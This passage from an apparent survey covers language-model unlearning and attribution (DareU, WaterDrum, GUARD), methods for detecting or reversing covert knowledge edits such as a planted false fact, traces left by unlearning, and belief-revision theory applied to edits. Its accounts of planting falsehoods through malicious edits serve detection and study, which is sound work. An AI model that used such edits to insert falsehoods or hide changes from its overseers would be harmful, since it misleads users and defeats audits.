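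$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D_i}\big[\mathrm{DA}(i,\,y_d)\big]$$

where 𝓕 is the set of owners who want their data removed, *D_i* is owner *i*'s dataset, and *y_d* is the model's response to a prompt about document *d*. An ideal attribution function would give every such response a score of about zero after perfect unlearning. This is simpler than choosing a separate target probability for each answer.

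Nobody has an ideal attribution function, and influence functions are too slow to run repeatedly during training. DareU instead uses a small language model, trained before unlearning to classify texts by which owner's dataset they come from. The probability this classifier assigns to an owner is the attribution score. The classifier stays fixed throughout unlearning.

The main model next answers prompts about the forget set, and the classifier scores successively longer parts of each response. The program converts a score *s* into a reward of ln(1 − *s*)/1.05, with a minimum of −1. A score of 0.1 gives a reward of about −0.10, a score of 0.5 gives −0.66, and any score above about 0.65 gives −1. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher rewards more likely, while a limit on each update stops the model changing too quickly. To protect everything else, the program also penalises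 the model for departing from its original answers to prompts about the retain set.

On the earlier question about the invented writer Edward Patrick Sullivan, the original model's answer scored 0.9998, the retrained model's made-up book title scored 0.0061, and a collapsed model's repetition of "keen" scored 0.2824. On this question, at least, the objective favors a sensible answer over gibberish.

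Lu, Pan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject categories, one of which they removed. The table gives ROUGE-L recall.

| Model and data | Forget set: original | Forget set: DareU | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: DareU | Retain set: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, TOFU | 0.908 | 0.407 | 0.381 | 0.797 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3-8B, TOFU | 0.848 | 0.465 | 0.375 | 0.718 | 0.827 |
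| Llama2-7B, abstracts | 0.825 | 0.456 | 0.172 | 0.704 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | 0.779 | 0.405 | 0.170 | 0.659 | 0.846 |

DareU beat every other method on a combined measure of forgetting and retention in all four tests. Its results on TOFU were fairly close to the retrained model's, but on the abstracts it reproduced more than twice as much of the forget set's wording as the retrained model did. Its performance on the retain set also dropped somewhat in every test. These experiments removed only fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether the method works for facts learned in pretraining.

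DareU did less well when the researchers added 400 paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set. A retrained model could then learn much of the same material from the paraphrases, so its score on the forget set rose to 0.559. DareU scored 0.453, which means it had forgotten too much. Training the original model a little more on the retain set gave 0.599 and a better combined score than DareU, 0.916 compared with 0.797. This test is closer to the case of the newspaper that wants its article on Merz removed.

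### What a low attribution score shows

DareU trains the model to lower the attribution score, so a fall in that score is weak evidence that the data's influence has gone. The model might only have learned to write responses that the classifier doesn't recognise. To check this, Lu, Pan and colleagues tested the unlearned Llama2 model on TOFU with other attribution functions. DareU's own classifier gave it an average score of 0.324, down from 0.738. A classifier built on a different model gave 0.423, down from 0.820. The fall was therefore not just due to a weakness in one classifier, although both classifiers learned the same task from the same texts and could share weaknesses.

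A third score, based on invisible characters placed in the training text to identify its owner, fell only from 0.854 to 0.703. This score may respond poorly to any unlearning, because it still fell only to 0.772 when the researchers trained directly against it. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers missed some remaining influence.

Other methods also got lower attribution scores while performing worse. On TOFU, gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.013 and NPO to 0.164, but gradient ascent left the model producing gibberish. The researchers retrained models for comparison but didn't report those models' average attribution score, so it is unclear what a score of 0.324 should be compared with.

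A masking experiment has been offered as further evidence that low attribution scores indicate real unlearning. As more words were masked in responses about the forget set, the attribution score and the overlap with the original text fell together. This shows that the classifier responds to the content of a text. It can't show whether the model still stores that content, because masking words in a response doesn't change the model that wrote it.

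DareU also worked almost as well with a poor classifier. When added noise reduced the classifier's accuracy from 87.7% to 48.8%, the combined score fell only from 0.816 to 0.771. The method apparently needs only a rough signal to move the model away from its old responses, so its success is not strong evidence that the classifier traces influence correctly. The researchers also had no independent way to identify a response's true source, so they measured accuracy by assuming that a response about an owner's document came from that owner's data.

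Tests that don't use the classifier give mixed results. DareU also lowered the ROUGE-L recall of the model's answers to paraphrased questions about the forget set to 0.321, close to the retrained model's 0.348. But membership inference, which uses the model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data, still worked on the scientific abstracts. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For Llama2, the score was 0.911 before unlearning, 0.880 after DareU, and 0.580 after retraining. For Qwen3, it stayed above 0.999 after DareU, compared with 0.681 after retraining.

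Lu, Pan and colleagues also trained unlearned models on the forget set again. The DareU model recovered the forgotten answers more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusals, but faster than the retrained model. This suggests some of the information survived. They warn that removing attribution may not certify that data is gone, and that users should verify unlearning in other ways.

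### Marking text before training

Watermarking can provide more direct evidence of a document's influence if someone watermarks the text before training. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that when an owner's text carries a detectable pattern, a model should reproduce traces of that pattern if it was trained on the text, and not otherwise.

This matters most when the forget and retain sets contain similar documents, such as reports of the same event by different news agencies. Lu, Niu and colleagues found that in such cases, a standard performance measure gave similar values for forgotten and retained documents, even in a perfectly retrained model. No threshold separated the two groups, so developers would need a retrained model to interpret the values.

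They therefore set two requirements for a good measure, *M*. It must be separable, meaning that when they test it on a retrained model, documents in the retain set should nearly always score higher than documents in the forget set. It must also be calibrated. If a model trains on the retain set and on *k* of the documents in the forget set *F*, its average score for the forget set should satisfy

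$$\mathbb{E}[M] \propto \frac{k}{|F|}$$

For example, if 100 of 400 forgotten documents still influence the model, the measure should be a quarter of what it would be if all 400 did. If none do, it should be zero. A data owner could then interpret the result without a retrained model, and would only need to send prompts to the unlearned one.

Lu, Niu and colleagues report that their watermark measure meets these requirements much better than existing measures. They were promoting their own method, but the basic argument is strong, because a watermark belongs to one owner's text while a fact can appear in anyone's. Two newspapers could both report Merz's election, each with its own watermark. If the model still names Merz but no longer produces the first newspaper's pattern, that is the result the newspaper should want under the strict definition of unlearning.

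A watermark can't show what happened to the fact, because unlearning might change the model's wording enough to remove the pattern without removing what the model had learned from the article. Lu, Pan and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help with models that have already learned from unmarked text.

### Attribution as a guide to unlearning

Attribution can also help developers decide how strongly to unlearn each document. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use it to limit damage to the retain set. For each example *i* in the forget set, their method computes

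$$a_i = \bar g_R \cdot g_i, \qquad w_i = n\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

where *g_i* is the example's gradient, *ḡ_R* is the average gradient over the retain set, *n* is the number of examples to forget, and τ controls how much the weights differ. A high value of *a_i* means that unlearning the example would also push up the loss on the retain set, so the method gives it less weight. Suppose there are two examples with scores of 0.03 and 0, and τ is 0.03, the value Niu and colleagues use. The first gets a weight of about 0.54 and the second gets 1.46.

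On TOFU, adding these weights to NPO raised ROUGE-L on the retain set from 78.5 to 89.3 out of 100, while the forget-set score fell slightly, from 35.2 to 33.8. The weights also raised gradient ascent's retain-set score from 0.18 to 22.4, which is still low. For a fact that many documents state, the weighting might bring unlearning a little closer to retraining. The gradient of one article about Merz's election probably resembles the gradients of other articles about it, so the method would do less to remove a fact that the retrained model would keep. The effect could be small, since *ḡ_R* averages over everything in the retain set.

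These scores don't show where the model learned anything. When computing them, Niu and colleagues replaced the retain set with questions and answers written by GPT-4, and the weighted version of NPO still reached 86.1 on the real retain set. The model had never trained on those substitute texts, so they can't have been the source of its knowledge. They were useful because they had a similar format and subject.

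Better retention also didn't bring the model closer to one that had never seen the forgotten data. On a collection of BBC news articles, the weights raised NPO's score for retained knowledge from 37.2 to 50.0. But a measure of privacy leakage based on membership inference went from 93.0 to 98.2, slightly further from the target range of −5 to 5. It had been −99.8 before unlearning, so NPO had already overshot the target without the weights.

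## Detecting that a model has been edited or unlearned

Source tracing returns training documents for any answer, so it can't distinguish a planted falsehood from a bad guess the model learned to make. An investigator can instead look for signs of editing or unlearning in the model's outputs, internal vectors or weights. These signs may be the only evidence when nobody kept a record of changes.

Detection is easiest when the suspect model's original is public. Subtracting the original weights shows every difference, and after a single ROME edit, that difference is the update. The methods below are for investigators who don't have the original weights, or whose suspect model has also been fine-tuned, so that most of its weights differ anyway.

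### Testing a list of suspect facts

The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* judge one fact at a time. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then prompted them for edited and unedited facts, rewording the prompts because an investigator wouldn't know the wording used for the edit. For each prompt, they recorded the final layer's output vector at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They gave these numbers to AdaBoost, a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples earlier trees got wrong. They trained it on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

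The classifier was tested on four editing methods. ROME and MEMIT calculate an update with a formula, while MEND and MALMEN use a second network trained to predict the weight change. The table gives the results for false statements from CounterFact. Precision is the share of flagged facts that were edited, and recall is the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged.

| Editing method | GPT-J, precision | GPT-J, recall | GPT-2 XL, precision | GPT-2 XL, recall |
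|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91.2% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| MEMIT | 79.0% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| MEND | 59.9% | 58.8% | 55.1% | 52.2% |
| MALMEN | 62.0% | 62.0% | 68.2% | 67.2% |

A control classifier given the same facts in the unedited models scored close to 50%, so the detector was good at finding ROME edits but only slightly better than guessing for MEND. Its best result was on zsRE, a set of question-and-answer pairs, where it detected ROME edits to GPT-J with 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall.

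The researchers attribute much of the success in detecting ROME edits to the edited model's high confidence in the new answer. MEND also makes the model more confident about unedited facts, which makes them harder to tell from edited ones. A classifier that used only the output probabilities found 96.1% of MEND's edits to GPT-J, but its precision was 63.5%. If half the test facts were edited, as the control results suggest, it also flagged about 55% of the unedited ones.

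An investigator who suspects that a fine-tuned model has been edited has no known edits from it to train a classifier on, but can edit the public base model, train the classifier on those edits, and apply it to the suspect model. This worked about as well as training on the suspect model itself. Using different datasets for training and testing lowered the scores somewhat for ROME and MEMIT. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE missed nearly every CounterFact edit in GPT-2 XL.

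All these tests assumed that the investigator knew the editing method. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a similar classifier could detect malicious edits made with ROME and MEMIT, but edits made with these methods were already the easiest to detect. The paper on the original classifier leaves edits made by fine-tuning, and models edited with several methods, to future work.

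The classifier also needs a list of facts to check. It could flag the krypton edit only if that list included what Marie Curie discovered.

Checking a long list of facts produces many false alarms. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 facts, ten of them edited with ROME. The CounterFact results for GPT-J imply that the classifier would catch about nine of the ten but would also flag about 870 unedited facts. Even the best zsRE scores would mean about 140 false alarms. Checking the flagged facts against reliable sources is still much less work than checking all 10,000, so the classifier could help an investigator decide where to look. It would be a poor basis for telling a user that someone had changed a particular answer.

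### Reading the new answer from the weights

Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, a method for identifying an edited fact's new object using only the edited matrix and the rest of the model's weights. It doesn't need a list of suspect facts.

In ordinary training, the input text varies while the model processes every text with the same weights. EditScope keeps the text fixed and varies one of the matrices. The text consists of five new tokens, *t*₁ to *t*₅, whose starting vectors are random. The program inserts an edited matrix *W′ᵢ* into the model and measures the probability of that edit's new object, *o′ᵢ*. It then adjusts the other weights in a single layer, φ, to make this object more likely:

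$$\min_{\phi}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{\phi,\,W'_i}(o'_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_5)$$

Youssef and colleagues trained with 600 matrices, each containing one edit, and the edits covered 20 kinds of relation. After training, an investigator can insert a matrix with an unknown edit and read the model's answer, which should be "krypton" for the Curie edit.

The table shows how often EditScope named the right object after ROME edits, including edits involving 11 kinds of relation missing from its training data.

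| Model | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works because the edit makes the new object excessively prominent in the matrix. The results for unseen relations are impressive, but an unseen relation can still have a familiar answer, because the same kinds of object, such as cities, countries and languages, occur in many of CounterFact's relations.

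EditScope is meant for an investigator who lacks the original matrix, but its 600 training examples are all edited copies of that matrix. Anyone who can make those copies has the original and could find the edit by subtraction. An investigator without the original would have to get the copies from someone else, or make practice edits on top of the unknown edit, which the experiments didn't test.

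EditScope gives only the object. To identify the relation, Youssef and colleagues trained another classifier on compressed versions of the edited matrices. It could tell two relations apart with 92% to 99% accuracy. With 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

If both methods succeeded on the Curie edit, the investigator would know that the edit concerned a discovery and that the new answer was krypton. They could then ask the model what various scientists discovered and see whose name produced "krypton". This would give the fact classifier the short list it needs.

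ROME's formula suggests a more direct way to find the subject. The update is Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, where *k\** is the subject's key. An investigator who could isolate the update could multiply its row direction by *C* to get the direction of *k\**, then compare that with the keys of candidate subjects. The edit doesn't change those keys, because the model computes them before applying the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues didn't test this method.

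### Removing an edit without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo edits without knowing what they were. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T, \qquad \tilde W'_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T$$

Singular value decomposition splits the edited matrix into a sum of parts, each a column *uᵢ* times a row *vᵢᵀ*, scaled by a singular value σᵢ. ROME's rank-one update has the same form. If the update is large enough, it should show up in the parts with the largest singular values, so the method drops the *k* largest parts.

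In GPT-2 XL, the largest part had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update (1 means identical directions). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest parts. Dropping one part therefore restored 87% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3. The best results for ROME with more parts dropped were as follows.

| Model | Parts dropped | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
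|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

An answer counted as restored if its first token matched the unedited model's. In GPT-J, the edited answer disappeared in nearly 98% of cases, but the original returned in only 80%. In most of the other 20%, the model gave a third answer.

A small example shows why removing an edit is easier than restoring the old answer. Suppose the original matrix is the identity and an edit adds 9 to its top-left entry. Dropping the largest part of the edited matrix then gives

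$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This removes the 9 that the edit added, but also the 1 that was there before, because you can't tell from the 10 alone how much came from the edit. A real matrix has many more parts, and the rest of the model can often still produce the old answer, but the method always discards some original information along with the edit.

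The method otherwise did little damage in the cases tested. In GPT-J, the divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original model's fell from 11.6 to 0.2. After the researchers dropped 15 parts, edited versions of Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks as before.

Reversing an edit also doesn't guarantee a true answer. Llama 3 completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" before one edit and with "for the New York Jets" after the reversal. If someone had corrected a model's answer for the chancellor of Germany from Scholz to Merz, a successful reversal would bring back Scholz.

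### When the editing method is unknown

How well EditScope and the reversal method work depends heavily on how the edit was made. EditScope identified the correct object for more than 99% of MEND edits. For MEMIT edits, it did so 91% of the time on Qwen2.5 but only 66% on Mistral-7B. It almost never worked on AlphaEdit edits, with success rates of 1.9% on GPT-2 XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights.

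The reversal method did much better with AlphaEdit, but it had to drop far more of the matrix. The table gives the best recovery of original answers, with the number of parts dropped from each edited matrix in brackets. The batches contained 1,000 facts, and the sequential tests inserted 1,000 facts in ten rounds of 100.

| Edits | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
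| MEND, single | 74% (1) | 71% (1) | – | – | – |
| MEMIT, single | – | – | – | 55% (33) | 75% (54) |
| MEMIT, batch | – | 59% (105) | – | 47% (1,065) | 67% (490) |
| MEMIT, sequential | 81% (750) | 59% (125) | – | 49% (565) | – |
| AlphaEdit, single | 81% (475) | – | 64% (2,162) | – | – |
| AlphaEdit, batch | 81% (550) | – | 63% (1,065) | – | – |
| AlphaEdit, sequential | 81% (465) | – | 62% (1,165) | – | – |

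These are the best results from a range of values of *k*, and the researchers could identify the best value because they knew the original answers. An investigator wouldn't know them and might choose a worse value. For MEND edits to GPT-J, dropping one part restored 71% of the original answers, but dropping two restored only 11%. The matrices edited in Llama 3 have at most 4,096 parts, so reversing a single AlphaEdit change meant discarding more than half of each matrix's parts. The researchers tested general ability only after removing 15 parts from models edited with ROME.

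Other ways of recovering old answers need more information. Holmov and colleagues needed a large set of known edits to train their shared mask. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and trained a short sequence of vectors to place before a prompt, which required known edits and access to the model from before the edits. Across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, this prefix restored the original model's top answer for 80% of edited facts not used in training. A version written in ordinary text tokens restored 49%.

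Such a prefix can also change a model's answers about unedited facts, so a changed answer doesn't prove that someone edited the fact. The same technique raised unedited models' accuracy on factual questions by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting.

Youssef and colleagues found a way to look for an edit without a list of facts or the original matrix. They gave a model 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia, dropped between 0 and 15 parts of a matrix, and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each passage. With GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for ROME-edited matrices and 1.37 for unedited ones. With Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't give a false alarm rate, and the comparison didn't include matrices fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose.

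An edited layer in a GPT model can also be detected by the unusual similarity between the rows of its matrix. ROME's update adds a multiple of the same vector to each row, and in the GPT models more than 80% of these additions point in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the average similarity between rows more than 175-fold for one kind of relation. In Llama 3, the additions are split about evenly between two opposite directions, so the similarity barely changes and this test doesn't work.

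### Traces of unlearning

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether a classifier could distinguish an unlearned model from the original. They used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from four chat models. They then asked both versions of each model 2,900 questions on the hazardous topics and 2,900 from a general exam. One classifier used the text of the responses, and another used the model's final activations, the vectors it converts into word probabilities.

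The table shows the accuracy for RMU on new questions, including general chat prompts that were not part of the training. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the lowest score across the three types of question.

| Model | Text, hazardous topics | Text, general exam | Text, general chat | Activations, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% |
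| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

For Zephyr, the text classifier was no better than guessing on general chat. It did best on unrelated questions with the largest model, but size may not be the reason, since the comparison covered only four models from different families. When Chen and colleagues trained text classifiers only on responses about the hazardous topics, accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 52–61%.

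NPO was much easier to detect. The text classifiers were at least 98.9% accurate for every model and type of question, but NPO had also badly damaged the models. Yi-34B's accuracy on the general exam fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, and some of its responses were strings of meaningless tokens. *Seamless Deception* (2026) argues that the classifiers may have detected this kind of damage rather than unlearning itself. That explanation is convincing for NPO but less so for RMU, which lowered general exam scores by less than four points and was still almost always detectable from activations.

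*Seamless Deception* also objects that the study didn't test the classifiers on new topics or other kinds of model. Chen and colleagues do report tests on other models. Activation classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were between 75% and 99% accurate on the other models, while the one trained on Llama was between 49% and 58% accurate. Chen and colleagues used the same hazardous topics throughout, so the objection about topics still stands.

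Chen and colleagues looked for where the change shows up by comparing activations from 3,000 responses to exam questions along the directions in which the activations varied most. NPO produced a clear shift in the last layer. RMU's shift was clearest in the middle layers it had modified, such as layer 7 in Zephyr and layers 13 to 15 in Yi. The RMU models' final activations showed no obvious shift along the main direction, but the classifier could still separate them from the original models' activations using more complex patterns.

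These classifiers learned to tell an original model from one unlearned version of it. The experiments had no control model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers' questions. Such fine-tuning might also shift the activations, so a classifier could mistake it for unlearning. The researchers also didn't test a model retrained without the hazardous texts. That model would answer differently from the original on those topics, so a classifier might detect a difference even if unlearning had worked perfectly. A trace is therefore evidence that a model differs from the original, but not that it still contains the forgotten data.

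Chen and colleagues then tried to identify which questions belonged to the forgotten topics. They used features such as entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. On hazardous questions, RMU raised Zephyr's entropy from 1.96 to 3.88, while NPO lowered it to 0.001. A rule that treats high uncertainty as a sign of forgetting would work for RMU but fail for NPO. By combining several features, they classified more than 70% of questions correctly in a balanced test. One feature compares the unlearned model's output with the original's, so an outsider would need both models to reproduce this exact test.

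### Details that the weights do not record

Even if every method worked perfectly, an investigator would recover only part of the change record. For the edits to the chancellor and Curie's discovery, they might recover the new answers, "Merz" and "krypton", and the old ones, "Scholz" and "radium". They would still need outside sources to learn that the chancellor edit was a correction and the Curie edit a falsehood, because the editing program never received the evidence for either.

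The weights also don't record when someone edited them. If someone adds two updates, *A* and *B*, to a matrix *W*, the result is *W* + *A* + *B* regardless of which update came first or whether they were made on the same afternoon or a year apart. A website that hosts the model might list an upload date and an account name, but the uploader may not be the person who edited the model.

It is just as hard to tell from traces of unlearning why it was done. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes unlearning done to mark a model so that its owner can recognise copies, rather than for privacy, copyright or safety. The owner picks questions that the model answers confidently and trains it to make those answers unlikely. If a suspect model also gives those answers unusually low probability, that is evidence that somebody copied the marked model. The owner can run this test only because they kept the questions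 and answers. An investigator without them might notice that the model does poorly on certain questions, but could not tell that the owner had caused this deliberately.

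## What a change to one fact requires of the others

Even a complete change record wouldn't show whether a model's other facts support the one that changed. After the chancellor edit, the model should name Merz and stop giving the Social Democrats as the chancellor's party. When someone removes a fact, the remaining facts may still imply it. Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied both problems under the name "belief revision". Their theories are about people and databases, but applying them to a language model doesn't require assuming that it believes anything.

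### Contraction and revision

The dominant theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody draws every conclusion from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted *K* as what a person is committed to believing.

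AGM describes three kinds of change. Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds a sentence *p* and its consequences. Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and keeps the result consistent. It consists of a contraction followed by an expansion:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

where ¬*p* means "not *p*".

Suppose a system accepts "A" and "if A then B", and therefore B. Deleting only B doesn't remove it, because the two premises still imply it, so the system has to give up one of them. AGM uses the largest subsets of *K* that don't imply B, called remainders. If A and B are the only basic sentences, there are two remainders, one that keeps A and one that keeps "if A then B". A selection rule then picks the better one, or keeps only what they share.

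Logic alone doesn't determine which premise to give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, roughly their usefulness in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched. A law of nature usually ranks above a single observation. In the chancellor example, the system accepts that Scholz is chancellor and that Germany has only one chancellor at a time, which together imply that Merz is not chancellor. The general rule is more entrenched, so the system gives up the belief about Scholz.

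AGM also requires that if someone gives up a belief and later regains it, everything lost with it comes back. This requirement, called recovery, is the most disputed part of the theory. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery would restore her beliefs in both a son and a daughter, although her only source for them was the novel. The set *K* contains sentences without their sources, so it can't represent the fact that the novel no longer counts as evidence.

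### Reasons, fit and reliability

According to foundations theories, a belief needs reasons, and someone who loses those reasons should give up the belief. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance systems applied this idea in software. Such a program stores each conclusion with the premises that support it, so the entry for B would list "A" and "if A then B". If someone withdraws A, the program withdraws B, then anything that depended only on B. If B also has independent support, such as "C" and "if C then B", the program keeps it.

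Coherence theories, which Gärdenfors defended, require only that beliefs fit together well. One practical argument for them is that people forget where they learned most of what they know, and keeping every reason would be burdensome. Coherence and foundations theories give different results for a system that has learned Scholz's party but not Merz's. After the edit, "the chancellor is a Social Democrat" contradicts nothing else in the system, so a coherence theory can allow it to stay, but a foundations theory requires withdrawing it because it depended on Scholz being chancellor.

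Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give a reason for it. ROME inserts any claim it is given, so the reliability of its edits depends on who chooses them. A team that checks each request against parliamentary records might have a reliable process, while an anonymous uploader probably doesn't.

For the Merz edit, a foundations theory would require the developer to record the evidence and find every stored fact that depended on Scholz being chancellor. A language model stores no list of reasons for its facts, so the developer would have to keep one elsewhere. Under a coherence theory, the developer would check whether the model's other facts fit the new one. Researchers can test this by asking the model questions, as most of the experiments do. A reliabilist would ask how often this team's edits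 are true, and whether the edited model still answers related questions correctly.

### What a correct edit would be

The right answers to those questions are often unclear. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with treating editing as belief revision, and the journal version of their paper lists 13.

Some edits leave open which other facts should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Similarly, if Curie discovered krypton, perhaps Ramsay and Travers didn't, or perhaps all three did, and someone else may have discovered radium. Developers also want to test editing methods on extreme claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese, but nobody can say what else would then be true, including whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

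The right response to an edit also depends on background beliefs. In Carl Hempel's raven paradox, seeing a green apple is very slight evidence that all ravens are black, because the apple is one fewer object that could have been a raven of another color. How much it counts depends on how many unseen objects there are, so two rational agents with different beliefs about that number can learn the same fact and reach different conclusions. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that took a model's background beliefs into account.

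Even ordinary facts are hard to turn into test questions. If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Other questions have no single answer. For example, CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", while a web search listed 13 professions for him.

A language model trained on text by many writers may imitate different people in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. A model can also express uncertainty by giving a word a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit might change one without the other. Hase and colleagues also see little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to produce rational revision, since pretraining on fixed text never required the model to revise anything.

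Keeping facts consistent also takes time away from other tasks. A person who notices something odd doesn't usually stop to work out all its implications, and a model that acts in the world would face a similar tradeoff.

### A test with an exact answer

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied, for example, affected their likely occupation. They then used a program to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, with some errors. A language model with 83 million weights, trained on this text, memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

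For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It counts how often the text gives each school for a person, adds one to each count, and converts the totals into probabilities. It then calculates the probability of an occupation as

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose there are only two schools. Eight sentences say a woman went to the first, where 30% of graduates are politicians, and none say she went to the second, where 80% are. The probability that she went to the first school is then 9/10, and the probability that she is a politician is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. An edit then changes her school to the second, with the same weight as 1,000 new sentences. The probability that she went to the second school rises to 1,001/1,010, and the probability that she is a politician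 rises to about 0.80.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small update to chosen matrices. The table shows the results for edits that should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as what the person's occupation is.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: answer matches the Bayesian model | 90% | 100% |
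| Dependent fact: answer matches the Bayesian model | 97% | 1% |
| Edited fact: average error in probability | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits worked every time, but the dependent answers almost never changed. In one case, the model learned that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at a different university, which in this world made her most likely a politician, but it still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer. The model also failed to treat a new statement as equivalent to the claim that the statement "is true", and its errors on this test rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Even before the edit, it hadn't learned what words like "not" and "or" mean, so the edit isn't the only cause of its poor logic.

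The 1% result comes from a small model and one editing method, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might do better. The test also uses an unusual kind of dependence. The program chose the occupation in each sentence based on the person's school, so the Bayesian answer is correct in this world. In real life, someone who had read several direct reports that Coates was a producer would not change their mind on learning that she had gone to a different university. A foundations theory would explain this easily, because the reports justify the belief independently of where she studied.

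### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested consequences that follow with certainty. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they collected 4,000 edits with questions about related facts. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, for example, the model should name Prince as the brother's sibling. It should also include the brother among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

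Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only related questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Nearly all edits carried over to other names for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8%. Accuracy on logical consequences was much lower, particularly for popular subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects are connected to so many other facts.

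When Cohen and colleagues examined failures after ROME edits, the model had returned to its original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a new wrong answer. The old fact surviving in the weights can therefore explain only some of the failures.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests edited models on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. For example, after an edit replacing Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but gave the new answer to only 7.4% of the chained questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%.

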